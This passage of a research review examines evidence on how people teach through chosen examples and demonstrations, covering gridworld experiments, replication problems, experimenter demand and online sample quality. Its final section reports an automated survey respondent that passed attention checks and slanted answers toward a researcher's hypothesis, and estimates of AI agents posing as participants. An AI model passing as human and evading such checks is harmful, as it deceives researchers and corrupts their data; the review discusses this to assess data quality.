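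In the third experiment, which was about causes, 30 of the 86 undergraduates taught a network of three variables, in which one variable might, for example, cause both of the others. Each teacher could see the arrows between the variables and try them out, and then chose two variables to switch on (or one variable twice) for a learner who couldn't see the arrows. If two variables each cause the third, the best plan is to switch on each cause once. Across the three kinds of network, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's choices was between 0.94 and 0.97. Such high correlations are fairly easy to get here, because each covers only six possible pairs and a model that identifies the one or two popular pairs will score well.

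People who had taught first were also better at learning from a teacher. In the causal experiment, they showed all four effects the model predicts for learners, while people who had only been learners showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that someone who has taught may remember which examples suit which concept, and so has less to work out as a learner. How people reason when they learn from a teacher may therefore depend on practice.

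Which examples teach best also depends on what the learner can perceive. In a 1997 experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart, and they preferred examples well away from the boundary, whereas teachers in the rectangle game had done the opposite. The 2014 model reproduces the semicircle result if it assumes that the learner can confuse similar shapes, but Shafto and colleagues added this assumption after the result was known.

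None of the three experiments measured whether learners recovered the concept a participant had tried to teach them. The experiments are good evidence that people choose examples that would work on the learner in the model, but they don't show whether the same examples work on a person.

### Good examples that failed to teach

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tested this with a task that was hard enough for teachers to fail but simple enough to analyze. Twenty online workers saw pictures of a machine and five blocks, lettered A to E. The machine came on whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, whatever else was there. The workers learned this rule and then produced between 3 and 20 examples, 8.2 on average, for someone who knew nothing about the machine. Their confidence that a learner would get the rule averaged 6.05 out of 7, and nobody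 gave a rating below 5.

Two hundred other workers, ten for each teacher, saw the examples and predicted whether the machine would turn on for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks. Half of them made at most one mistake. The other half were right 70.6% of the time, which Aboody and colleagues interpret as partial learning because it is above chance. But the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so answering "off" every time would score 74%, and many of the learners in this half may have understood very little.

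Aboody and colleagues designed the task to produce failures, so its 50% failure rate does not indicate how often teaching fails elsewhere. They had reason to expect failures, since fewer than half of the learners learned the rule in a pilot with 11 teachers and 11 learners (*NSF GRFP Research Plan Fall 2016*, 2016).

The learners' explanations indicate what went wrong. Of the 200 learners, 104 described the rule correctly. Another 42 knew that a particular combination of blocks was needed but named the wrong one. A further 45 had the wrong kind of rule in mind. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and others thought the blocks had to form an English word, as B and E do. The remaining nine gave uninformative answers.

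To find out whether the teachers had chosen bad examples, Aboody and colleagues gave the examples to a computer model of a pedagogic learner. With a set of 30 possible rules, each involving one or two blocks, the model gave the right rule a probability above 95% using the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers. The researchers then expanded the set to 120 rules by adding more complicated ones, such as "B together with either C or E". With this set, the examples from only five teachers were enough. Whether the examples were good therefore depended on which rules the learner considered possible.

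None of these sets included rules about spacing or spelling. A second study addressed such rules by narrowing what real learners would consider. Two hundred new participants first saw two other machines, one that ran on a single block and one that needed three, and then saw the same examples as before. Of these participants, 75% described the rule correctly, up from 52%. The average score on the 31 combinations rose to 92%, from about 85% in the first study.

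The number of explanations of the wrong kind fell from 45 to 7, but the number of learners who named the wrong combination barely changed, from 42 to 39. About a fifth of learners still failed after the experimenters had shown them what sort of rule to look for. It isn't clear whether their teachers overlooked some combinations or the learners didn't work through the evidence. The second study had no group that practiced on something unrelated, so practice may account for part of the improvement, but practice alone would not easily explain why only one kind of error became rarer.

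Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers chose informative examples but misjudged how many possibilities a beginner would consider. They connect this misjudgment with earlier findings that tutors overestimate how much their students have understood. The 2023 journal version is titled *When naïve pedagogy breaks down*.

### Who supplies the learner's hypotheses?

The two sets of results appear to conflict because the researchers measured different things. Shafto and colleagues compared teachers' choices with a model that already contained the right set of hypotheses. By that standard, most of the machine teachers also did well, since their examples were good enough for a learner considering 30 rules.

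In the rectangle game, the experimenters supplied the hypotheses, and teacher and learner both knew that the answer was a rectangle. The set of possible rectangles was fixed, though not small; the model, which uses a coarse grid, has 196. *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students* (Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) explains that models of this type assume that teacher and learner share a set of hypotheses. A person teaching the block machine had to imagine the set of hypotheses herself, and she already knew the answer.

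A simplified version of the machine illustrates the difference. Suppose the teacher thinks a learner will consider three rules: B alone starts the machine, E alone starts it, or it needs both. She shows that the machine stays off with B alone, stays off with E alone, and starts with both. The table shows what each rule predicts for these examples and the probability that a literal learner gives each rule, having started with equal probabilities.

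| Possible rule | B | E | B and E | Probability with three rules | Probability with four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B starts it | on | off | on | 0 | 0 |
| E starts it | off | on | on | 0 | 0 |
| It needs B and E | off | off | on | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any two blocks start it | off | off | on | not considered | 1/2 |

These examples are as good as any could be for a learner who considers only three rules, because they leave only the right one. A learner who also considers "any two blocks" can't tell whether that rule or "B and E" is correct. If "any two blocks" seemed twice as likely as "B and E" at the start, it still will at the end, with a probability of 2/3. Showing that A and C together leave the machine off would rule out "any two blocks", but the teacher has no reason to show this unless she thinks of that rule. She can't detect the problem from her own confidence either, because by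 her reckoning the learner must now be certain.

A pedagogic learner could do better here by reasoning that someone teaching "any two blocks" would have shown several different pairs, and so settling on B and E. Aboody and colleagues tested how much this reasoning adds by running a version of their model that treated the examples as if nobody had chosen them. With 30 rules, the number of teachers whose examples brought the model to 95% confidence in the right rule fell from 15 to 13. With 120 rules, it fell from five to two. The reasoning therefore helped, but it didn't make up for the missing examples. It also assumes that the teacher had thought of the alternative and would have taught it differently, which doesn't seem to have been true of these teachers.

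Results from the rectangle game support the prediction that people will teach well under the conditions of an assistance game, where the human knows what the machine considers possible. The block machine experiment is closer to the situation of someone who owns a new robot.

### Designed boards and bead necklaces

More recent tasks give teachers more freedom. Liquin, Luzuriaga and Gureckis (2023), in *Teaching and Learning Through Pedagogical Environment Design*, studied people who teach by arranging the place where someone else will learn, as a museum designer does. In their version of the gridworld with safe and dangerous colors, each of 33 teachers painted the 20 middle squares of a board in three colors, instead of walking a route, to help another player learn which colors were safe. There are about 3.5 billion ways to paint the squares, so a teacher could not compare them all, whereas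 a teacher choosing among six pairs of causes can.

Teachers differed in how they used this freedom. Fourteen said they had tried to make the player cross every color, and 91% of the reasonably short paths on their boards crossed every color, compared with 67% on the other boards. Only three teachers said they had marked out an obvious safe path. Many of the remaining boards contained a path of a single safe color, but nearly as many contained a path of a single dangerous color, which a player could easily mistake for a hint.

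Liquin and colleagues then showed eight of the boards to 110 learners, who guessed which colors were safe before playing. The learners were right about 61% of the time and did reliably better than chance on four of the eight boards. Telling them that a teacher, rather than a random computer program, had designed the boards made no detectable difference to their guesses. Guessing before playing was a hard test for half of the boards, because their designers expected the player to learn by stepping on the colors. The researchers had deliberately not told the teachers how the learner would learn, and many guessed wrong.

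In this study, the teacher doesn't have to choose among ready-made examples or demonstrate anything herself. The set of possible answers is still small and fixed, as in the gridworld, and she can't change her board after seeing how a learner does.

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), teachers taught a set of parts that the learner could reuse. Each of 151 teachers saw three "motifs", short patterns of two or three orange and green beads, and made one ten-bead necklace containing all three. They did this for 18 sets of motifs. Unlike the teachers in the rectangle game, they had real learners. Another 295 people saw single necklaces, tried to identify the motifs and made new necklaces from them.

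Under the model of teaching, the best necklaces are compatible with few wrong sets of motifs. For example, if the two colors are written as 0 and 1 and the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 is compatible with 13 wrong sets and 0001100011 with 46, so the first is the better choice. People's necklaces fitted this model better than they fitted random selection among the valid necklaces. But they were simpler than the model predicts, and they tended to present the motifs one after another from the left. To teach 00, 100 and 101, for example, people were more likely to make 0010010100, which begins with the three motifs in order, whereas 1000000101 is the better choice under the model.

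Learners named more motifs correctly from the human teachers' necklaces than from the model's, and more from the model's than from random ones, without knowing which were which. The teachers apparently relied on a habit they shared with their learners of reading from left to right. A machine that learned by the standard model would miss the information conveyed this way, because the model does not include that habit.

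Even so, learners correctly named an average of only 0.99 of the three motifs. There are 12 possible motifs, so someone who named three different ones at random would get 0.75 right on average. Scores were low mostly because one necklace usually fits many sets of motifs. Even a simulated learner that considered only the sets compatible with the necklace averaged 1.17. In 30% of trials, learners named motifs that didn't fit the necklace, possibly because they weren't paying attention.

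The necklace task therefore let teachers construct their own examples and tested whether people learned from them. But the instructions still defined the hypotheses by telling everyone that there were three motifs of two or three beads each. The software also rejected any necklace that lacked one of the motifs, so teachers couldn't make the most basic mistake. Ham and colleagues point out that nobody learns to knit a moss stitch from a single example. A knitting teacher watches the novice try and then corrects the work, which the teachers in this experiment couldn't do.

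## Which results have been repeated, and by whom

There is less gridworld evidence on showing than the number of papers suggests. Three papers by Ho and colleagues (2016, 2018 and 2021) and one by Milli and Dragan (2019) all analyze routes across the board with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and the same 58 people almost certainly produced all of those routes.

### One set of routes in four papers

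Ho and colleagues in 2018 and Milli and Dragan in 2019 both named the 2016 experiment as their source, and the public files are consistent with this. The GitHub account markkho has a code repository, *Teaching with and Learning from Demonstration*, that contains one file of demonstrations from the second experiment of 2016 and one file of observers' judgments from 2018. The account smilli has a repository with the same description.

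Experiment 1a of the 2021 article has its own methods section, but it is almost certainly the 2016 experiment reported again. Both recruited 60 people, excluded two for missing data, used eight reward functions, and paid a bonus of 2 cents per point. A careful repetition could have had the same details, but the observers' results make that very unlikely. The 2018 observers watched 464 recordings from 2016, and the observers in Experiment 1b of the 2021 article watched 464 recordings from Experiment 1a. In both the 2018 and 2021 papers, the coefficient for accuracy is 0.40 for showing (standard error 0.11) and 0.13 for telling observers about the teaching (standard error 0.07). The two coefficients for observers' confidence and their standard errors are also identical. Two separate groups of 1,856 people would not produce the same eight numbers, so these must be the same observers watching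 the same recordings. In a note to the 2021 article, Ho and colleagues call the two earlier papers preliminary versions of the work.

The difference in tile variety between the Show and Do groups is 0.11 in the 2016 paper and 0.16 in the 2021 article, but this may only be a change of unit. Tile variety is an entropy, so its size depends on the base of the logarithm. If the 2016 paper uses natural logarithms and the 2021 article uses base 2, the figures match, since 0.11/0.693 is about 0.16.

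Readers can also mistake the 2016 paper for a recent one, because a version of it appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in October 2026. The arXiv version contains the same two experiments that Ho and colleagues presented at the 2016 NIPS conference, with no new participants.

The table separates new participants from reused data.

| Paper and experiment | Source of the routes | New demonstrators | New observers |
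|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2016, three goals | New | 59 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2016, colored tiles | New | 58 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2018 | 2016, colored tiles | 0 | 1,856 |
| Milli and Dragan, 2019 | 2016, colored tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2021, Experiments 1a and 1b | 2016, colored tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2021, Experiment 2a | New | 80 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2021, Experiment 2b | Experiment 2a | 0 | 320 |

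The three independent samples total 197 demonstrators, assuming nobody took part twice. Data from the 2,176 observers help show how well people learn from these routes, but don't add to the evidence that people choose different routes when asked to teach.

Reanalysis can still be useful. In 2021, for example, Ho and colleagues compared the models of doing and showing more strictly than they had in 2016. They fitted both models to each person, then tested each condition as a whole. The extra parameters for teaching significantly improved the fit in the Show condition (χ²(87) = 391.60) but not in the Do condition (χ²(87) = 100.78, p = .15).

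Reanalysis cannot correct for an unusual sample, and these models also depend on the data they explain. Ho and colleagues developed the 2018 model after seeing the 2016 routes, and they chose the settings for its simulated demonstrators to make the simulated routes resemble the human ones. Milli and Dragan then used the same settings for their robots and tested the robots on those human routes. This should have favored the robot designed to treat the routes as teaching, so it is more surprising that this robot did no better than the literal one.

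### Three samples from one group of researchers

The results from the three samples support each other. Calculated from the printed test statistics, the difference between showing and doing was about 1.0 standard deviation on the three-goal grid, 0.9 for tile variety on the colored board, and 1.2 for jumps per round on the jumper boards. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce three differences that large in the predicted direction. The jumper experiment is a conceptual replication of the other two because it tests the same claim about teachers but gives them a different kind of information to convey.

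The features the samples share are a bigger concern than chance. Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil worked on all three experiments and used similar instructions in each. They also chose a different measure for each board, one on which their theory predicted a difference. That is a reasonable way to test a theory, but "about one standard deviation" therefore describes the behaviors most likely to change, not how much people's behavior changes overall when they teach.

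Milli and Dragan belong to a different group, but they collected no new routes. None of the four papers includes a second sample on the three-goal grid or the colored board, so they don't show whether new participants on those boards would behave as the first ones did. A direct replication would be fairly easy to run. A new team would need about 85 people per condition, or 170 in all, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Ho and colleagues paid their participants a base of $1 plus the bonus, so the study would be cheap even at several times those rates. The new team could also commit to its measures in advance, which would make the study a fair test of the unpredicted swerving on the three-goal grid.

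The 2021 article also covers three published studies of infants and children, but these are not replications of the showing effect either. In one, by Butler and Markman (2012), children watched an experimenter tidy up some paperclips and a block called a "blicket". The block landed on the paperclips and picked them up, as a magnet would. This seemed accidental to one group and deliberate to another, while a third group first heard "Look, watch this". The children then got blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds in the third group explored the blocks more and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. Ho and colleagues showed that their model of a pedagogic learner reproduces the four-year-olds' results. However, the experimenter followed a script, so the study tests how children interpret a demonstration, not how people choose one.

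Research on choosing examples has a similar imbalance. The two block-machine studies by Aboody and colleagues had 400 learners in total, but all of them saw examples from the same 20 teachers. But two separate teams, Shafto and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, found a preference for teaching a category with its two extremes and its middle. Neither study directly replicated the other, but the gridworld results lack this kind of independent support.

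### Demonstrating to a live learner

The closest tests of showing outside the gridworlds come from a cooperative game that Sumers, Ho and Griffiths introduced in *Show or Tell?* (2020). The learner, another participant playing at the same time, steered a robot around a screen to collect objects worth between -10 and 10 points. The 20 objects were in clusters of five, and a round lasted 8 seconds, so the learner had time to visit only one cluster. Circles added points, squares subtracted points, and triangles were worth nothing. The color of a circle or square determined how many points it added or subtracted.

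The teacher could see what each object was worth and watched the learner play. After each of the ten rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, and others demonstrated by playing the same level while the learner watched. Both partners received the same bonus, which depended only on the learner's score. The learner saw the demonstrator's score, but it didn't affect the bonus, so a demonstrator could pick up a bad object to show that it was bad without losing money.

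Sumers and colleagues recruited 547 people and analyzed 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. In 83 of the pairs, the teacher gave demonstrations. The natural comparison for these teachers is the 56 solo players who had the same information, including what the objects were worth, but had nobody to teach.

Most demonstrators simply played for the highest possible score. Their total scores up to the ninth round did not differ detectably from those of the solo players (t(137) = −0.94, p = .35). In the rounds where demonstrators scored less than the maximum, the researchers found no clear strategy, such as collecting a single object to reveal its value.

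This result fits poorly with the idea that people who intend to teach generally depart from efficient play. It doesn't prove that the demonstrators had stopped teaching, though, because the estimate is imprecise. If the minus sign means that demonstrators scored lower, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half a standard deviation below the solo players to about a fifth of a standard deviation above them.

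Scores are also a poor way to detect showing. On the colored board, the Show and Do groups won about the same number of points even though their routes clearly differed. In the object game, a player can collect the same objects in a different order, or steer widely around a square to draw attention to it, without changing her score. But the time limit made detours harder in the object game than on the colored board. A demonstrator who went to a second corner to point out a bad object would have had no time left to show the good ones.

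Another handicap was that the experimenters had hidden the shapes and colors from 47 of the 83 demonstrators. These teachers knew that an object was worth 9 points but not that the learner saw it as a pink circle, so they could hardly choose objects to teach a rule about circles. Comparing them with the 36 who could see everything is therefore the better test of showing. The total scores of these two groups did not differ significantly either (t(82) = −1.61, p = .11), but the estimated difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If the minus sign means that the teachers who saw everything scored lower, the difference is in the direction that showing would produce.

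Finally, playing well may already have been a good way to teach. In the object game, unlike on the colored board, even a literal demonstrator has to take or leave each object in her cluster. If she collects three circles and avoids two squares, the learner gets evidence about all five objects. A pedagogic demonstrator might then do almost the same thing, and finding no difference would fit the theory. Sumers and colleagues did not calculate what a pedagogic demonstrator would do in their game, so we can't tell how large a difference to expect.

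The learners' results suggest some room for improvement. Learners who saw demonstrations averaged about 100 points, compared with 59 for solo players who saw only shapes and colors and 168 for solo players who saw the values. Those who saw demonstrations mostly learned that circles were good, but not how much the color mattered. Since the demonstrator's score was visible, a demonstrator could have shown what a pink circle was worth by collecting only one. A few rounds like that might have taught learners how much color mattered, but the researchers saw no sign that people tried this.

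### The larger follow-up

Sumers, Ho, Hawkins and Griffiths ran a simpler version of the game for a 2023 article with the same main title, and preregistered both experiments. Each object was worth +1 or −1, and the rule involved color, shape and whether the object was solid or hollow. The first experiment had 416 people in 208 pairs. The advantage of language over demonstration grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that all triangles are good.

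In the second experiment, which had 568 participants, the researchers counted how often demonstrators played for points. Of the 1,430 demonstrations, 1,078 (75%) earned the highest score possible on their level. This rate did not differ significantly across conditions (F(3,139) = 1.515, p = .213), which varied the difficulty of the rule and whether the teacher could see the objects' features. The result weakens the tentative evidence in the 2020 data that teachers who could see the features gave up points to teach.

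This experiment had no solo players, so we don't know how often people would have reached the maximum if they had only been playing. The other 25% of demonstrations could be attempts to teach or mistakes by people with 8 seconds to steer around a screen. Some of the demonstrations with the highest score may also have been attempts to teach. On the second level, nearly all demonstrators collected five good objects in the bottom right corner and then moved as far as they could toward the top right, which was the next best corner. They might have been showing the learner where else to look, but a player who was just trying to collect more would have done the same.

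Participants' ratings offer one reason why demonstrators might not have tried harder. When the rule was moderately complex, demonstrators rated their part of the game as easy, while learners rated theirs as hard. Sumers and colleagues suggest that demonstration leaves most of the work to the learner, who has to figure out the reason for each action.

The follow-up did repeat one of the main results from 2020. When the experimenters hid the objects' features from teachers, teaching in words became much less effective, while demonstration was largely unaffected. The result held with a new rule, a new scoring system and participants from a different online marketplace. It is one of the better-supported findings about demonstration, although three of the four researchers had also run the first study. The result may also be partly due to the lack of elaborate demonstration, since a demonstrator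 who just plays well doesn't need to know what the learner sees.

Ho worked on both the gridworld experiments and the object game, so researchers' differing loyalties probably don't explain the different results. More likely, people had different reasons to depart from efficient play in the two tasks. Efficient play on the colored board left out much of what the learner needed, and demonstrators could add it with a few key presses. In the object game, efficient play already conveyed a good deal, and adding more meant giving up part of an 8-second demonstration. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving demonstrators 30 seconds.

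### A tutoring result that did not recur

Another team has repeated a well-known tutoring experiment with many more people. In the original 1978 study, Wood, Wood and Middleton compared four ways of teaching children a difficult construction task. Tutors demonstrated the task, explained it in words, switched between the two, or used "contingent" instruction, adjusting their help to how the child was doing. Children who received contingent instruction were significantly better at completing the task. The result became a foundation for "scaffolding", the practice of giving a learner the right help at the right time and withdrawing it when she can manage alone.

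The study included only 32 children, eight for each method. With groups that small, the difference between two groups has to exceed about 1.1 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, notes that the reported effect counts as "huge" by the usual standards. Hendrick also confirmed with the later study's lead author that nobody had carried out a close replication in the following 45 years.

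The later study, *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025), was a preregistered direct replication. The researchers randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four methods. With about 71 children per method, a difference of a third of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. The tutors spent about as long on instruction as the original tutors and were almost as accurate (68.9% compared with 70%). When the children were tested on their own afterward, those who had received contingent instruction did no better than the others.

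The open-research organization FORRT lists only one replication of the 1978 study *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* in its atlas of replications. It was done by Smit and colleagues, and FORRT classifies it as failed. According to Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit concluded that scaffolding doesn't really work that well. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which tested one kind of contingent help on one task with children of one age. The experiment is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but a smaller benefit, or a benefit for older learners, is still possible.

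We can't infer from one failed replication how often findings about teaching hold up. The gridworld experiments also had larger groups than the 1978 study, so their estimates are less likely to be as badly inflated. In the replication, the tutors carried out the method about as well as those in the original study, but the learners didn't show the expected benefit. Evidence that people change their behavior when they teach therefore isn't enough to show that learners benefit from the change.

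Ho and colleagues measured the benefit to learners and found it with two separate groups of demonstrators, one on the colored board and one on the jumper boards. In this respect, their result has more support than the 1978 result did. But their observers only had to answer questions about the board they had just watched, whereas the three-year-olds in the 1978 study had to solve a problem by themselves after the tutor stopped helping.

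## Who took part, what they were told and how they were paid

A direct replication of the gridworld experiments would copy their instructions and payments, so even if it succeeded, we wouldn't know how much the results depend on either. On the three-goal grid, participants in the Do condition read "The reward is at location X", with one of the three symbols in place of X. Those in the Show condition read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X". Ho and colleagues repeated this prompt on every round. On the colored board, the prompt was "Show your partner that the safe colors are", followed by the colors.

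### Teaching on request

By using the word "show", the experimenters gave participants a goal they might not have had otherwise. We can therefore learn from the results how people teach once someone has told them to, but not how often they would decide to teach on their own.

The prompts also told participants what to convey, whereas someone with a new robot has to notice that it doesn't know where the glasses go before she can think to teach it.

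A machine that tries to recognize teaching needs a good estimate of how often people teach unprompted. Suppose that one user in five teaches without being asked, the rest just do the task, and both groups take the disambiguating path as often as people did on the three-goal grid (61% when teaching, 35% when not). Out of 100 users, about 12 will take that path while teaching and 28 while just doing the task, so the probability that a user who takes it is teaching is only about 30%. If half of all users taught, it would be 64%. The gridworld experiments provide the two rates, but not the share of people who teach unprompted.

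### Guessing what the researcher wants

A request to teach is different from experimenter demand, which arises when participants act as they think the researcher hopes they will. A Show participant who takes a detour to inform her partner is following the instructions. She would be responding to demand if she doubted that the partner existed but circled a purple tile because she thought the researcher wanted to see something unusual. Her route would look the same in the data, but she would have no reason to take it when teaching a robot at home.

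Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,254 people on Prolific, an online marketplace where researchers recruit participants. One experiment used a dictator game, in which a person decides how to divide money with someone else. Another used a moral dilemma, and the third an exercise intended to change attitudes toward a group. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, what the study's hypothesis was. This changed what participants believed the study was about, but it had no detectable effect on their behavior, judgments or attitudes. None of the three experiments included a teaching task. (Fiery Cushman, one of the gridworld researchers, is also an author of this study.)

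Other researchers have found that demand has an effect, though usually a small one. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The effect varied widely, and the expected range for a new study is from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 toward it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks.

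The differences between showing and doing were around one standard deviation, so an average demand effect would account for perhaps a fifth of them. An unusually large demand effect could account for most of the difference on the colored board.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to produce misleading results by asking some participants to do them a favor and choose a higher amount than they normally would, and asking others to choose a lower one. In one task, 236 undergraduates said how much they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average. The overall average was $1.87, and the students asked to go lower still offered $1.74. Among students, Mechanical Turk workers and Prolific workers, such requests never eliminated or reversed an effect that the researchers expected to find. But in the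 larger online samples, making opposite requests in two conditions could create a difference where there should have been none.

That exception is relevant to showing, because the worry is that demand created the whole effect. However, the shifts were small, and the gridworld samples were too small to detect them reliably. The designs also gave participants few clues about what the researchers expected. Each person saw only one condition, so a Show participant didn't know that the researchers would compare her with people who were just playing. On the jumper boards, a participant who wanted to please the researchers would have had to work out that a failed jump over a red tile is still informative. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

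Demand probably isn't the main explanation, then, but nobody has tested it with a teaching task. The 2018 method would work here. Researchers could tell some Show participants that they expect teachers to take detours, tell others that they expect direct routes, and measure how much the two groups' routes differ.

### Paying for a partner's success

In both experiments, the Show condition changed what participants earned money for as well as their instructions. On the three-goal grid, Do participants earned a bonus for the goals they reached, while Show participants earned one for how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their moves. On the colored board, both groups earned points for their own play, and Show participants expected to receive their partner's points as well. This arrangement resembles the shared payoff of an assistance game.

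On the colored board, a misinformed partner would have cost the teacher only 4 cents for each dangerous tile the partner stepped on. People taught anyway, which suggests they did so largely because they were asked to, although saving even 4 cents may have seemed worth a few extra key presses.

Teaching mattered much more on the jumper boards, where a correct answer from the partner left the teacher with 100 more points than a wrong one. With strong jumpers, a risky jump therefore increased the teacher's points on average if it raised the partner's chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points. With weak jumpers, the threshold was 7.5 percentage points.

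On the colored board, the partner's performance didn't affect anyone's pay. Ho and colleagues calculated each bonus as if the partner had done as well as possible, so a participant who taught nothing received as much for her partner's play as the best teacher did. This didn't weaken the incentive for people who believed the instructions, because they couldn't know about it while they played. But people who take part in many online studies may have learned to doubt that their partners are real, and the articles don't report any check of whether participants had such doubts.

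Demonstrators also got no feedback from learners, so those whose routes were confusing couldn't find out and improve on the next board. But people don't always give elaborate demonstrations even when they have a live learner and are paid for that learner's success. Most demonstrators in the object game had both and simply played for points.

### Separating the request from the payment

An experiment with four groups could separate the influence of the instructions from that of the payment. All participants would know which colors are safe and that another person will watch their route and then play a new board. Half would read "Show your partner that the safe colors are orange and purple", and half would read only "The safe colors are orange and purple". Within each half, some participants would earn a bonus based on the points their partner actually wins. The others would get a flat payment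 equal to the average of those bonuses, so that average pay is the same whether or not it depends on the partner's score.

A fifth group would play without a partner and serve as the baseline. The table lists the clearest patterns that could emerge from comparing the other four groups with it.

| Groups that choose more informative routes than the baseline | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both groups told to teach, whether or not they earn the partner's points | People teach because someone asks them to. A designer can get teaching by asking for it, but shouldn't assume it otherwise. |
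| Both groups that earn the partner's points, whether or not they are told to teach | People work out for themselves that teaching pays, as the theory of assistance games predicts. |
| Only the group with both the request and the payment | Each is useless without the other, and the existing experiments describe a special case. |
| Every group except the one with neither | Either is enough, so the result should extend to many settings. |
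| All four groups | Knowing that someone will watch and learn is enough. |

The existing experiments cover only the baseline group and the group with both the request and the payment, so the results so far are compatible with all five patterns. The group with neither the request nor the payment would be especially useful to designers, because it is closest to people who know that an AI system learns from their choices but have no particular stake in what it learns.

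The results might also fall between these patterns. Suppose the request changes people's routes by 0.8 standard deviations when they earn the partner's points and by 0.4 when they don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two effects, the researchers would need about 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 in all, compared with the 58 in the colored-board experiment.

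### Crowdworkers as a population

All three samples of gridworld demonstrators came from Mechanical Turk. Workers there, like those on Prolific, are adults who choose to do short online tasks for small payments. They are more varied than undergraduates, but they aren't a random sample of any country, let alone the world, and people in different cultures teach in different ways. They are also used to software and to following written instructions closely, so they are a reasonable stand-in for people who label data for AI companies, but a poorer one for a retired person using a household robot for the first time.

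Researchers disagree about how attentive these workers are. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that only 2.6% of the participants in their Mechanical Turk study gave usable data. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, replied that this figure is unusually low and that researchers are responsible for quality control. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik added that Webb and Tangney had used raw data without basic checks and had paid too little for a long and boring task. Sulik expects between 5% and 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

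Much of the poor data seems to come from real people. Leib Litman, who co-founded the recruitment company CloudResearch, studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of such data. When his team showed these workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian names. In video interviews, the team met people who spoke little English and were filling out surveys for the money.

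Participants who can't or don't read the instructions would usually make the difference between showing and doing look smaller, because someone who misses the word "show" will just head for the goal. If one in ten Show participants did this, a true difference of one standard deviation would appear as about 0.9. Ho and colleagues excluded people only for missing data, so their estimates may be somewhat too small for this reason. But participants first had to get through a long training phase, with 16 practice rounds on the colored board, which probably discouraged some of the least interested.

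Random key presses are more worrying, because they can be mistaken for showing. But participants in the Do group revisited an average of only 0.10 positions per round on the colored board, so almost none of them could have been pressing keys at random. If the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the Show group probably had few such participants too.

Inattention is a greater problem for the people who judged the demonstrations. Their task was much like a survey, where a careless answer looks the same as an honest mistake. Observers who guess bring the accuracy of both groups closer to 50%, which would make the benefit of showing look smaller than it is but wouldn't create a false benefit.

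### Chatbots and automated participants

AI systems can now take part in online studies too. Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, PNAS, 2025). It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Westwood cites a 2024 finding that 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions.

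Ho and colleagues had finished all their experiments by the end of 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available, so chatbots could not have affected the gridworld data. Chatbots are a problem for anyone who wants to replicate the work now.

Estimates of how common automated respondents are vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found automated respondents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on the other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. Differences in quality between the platforms' human participants had an effect several times larger. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded this study and employs two of its authors. Westwood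 objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests and found failure rates between 6% and 41% on seven platforms. The rate was 6% on Prolific and about 40% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures were probably human, since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed. If people fail as often online and the tests caught every AI respondent, the share of AI respondents on Prolific would be nearer 4%. Both studies suggest that a new team should avoid Mechanical Turk, even though using it would make a replication more exact.

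Part of the disagreement is about what counts as contamination. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help, an AI agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a platform. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

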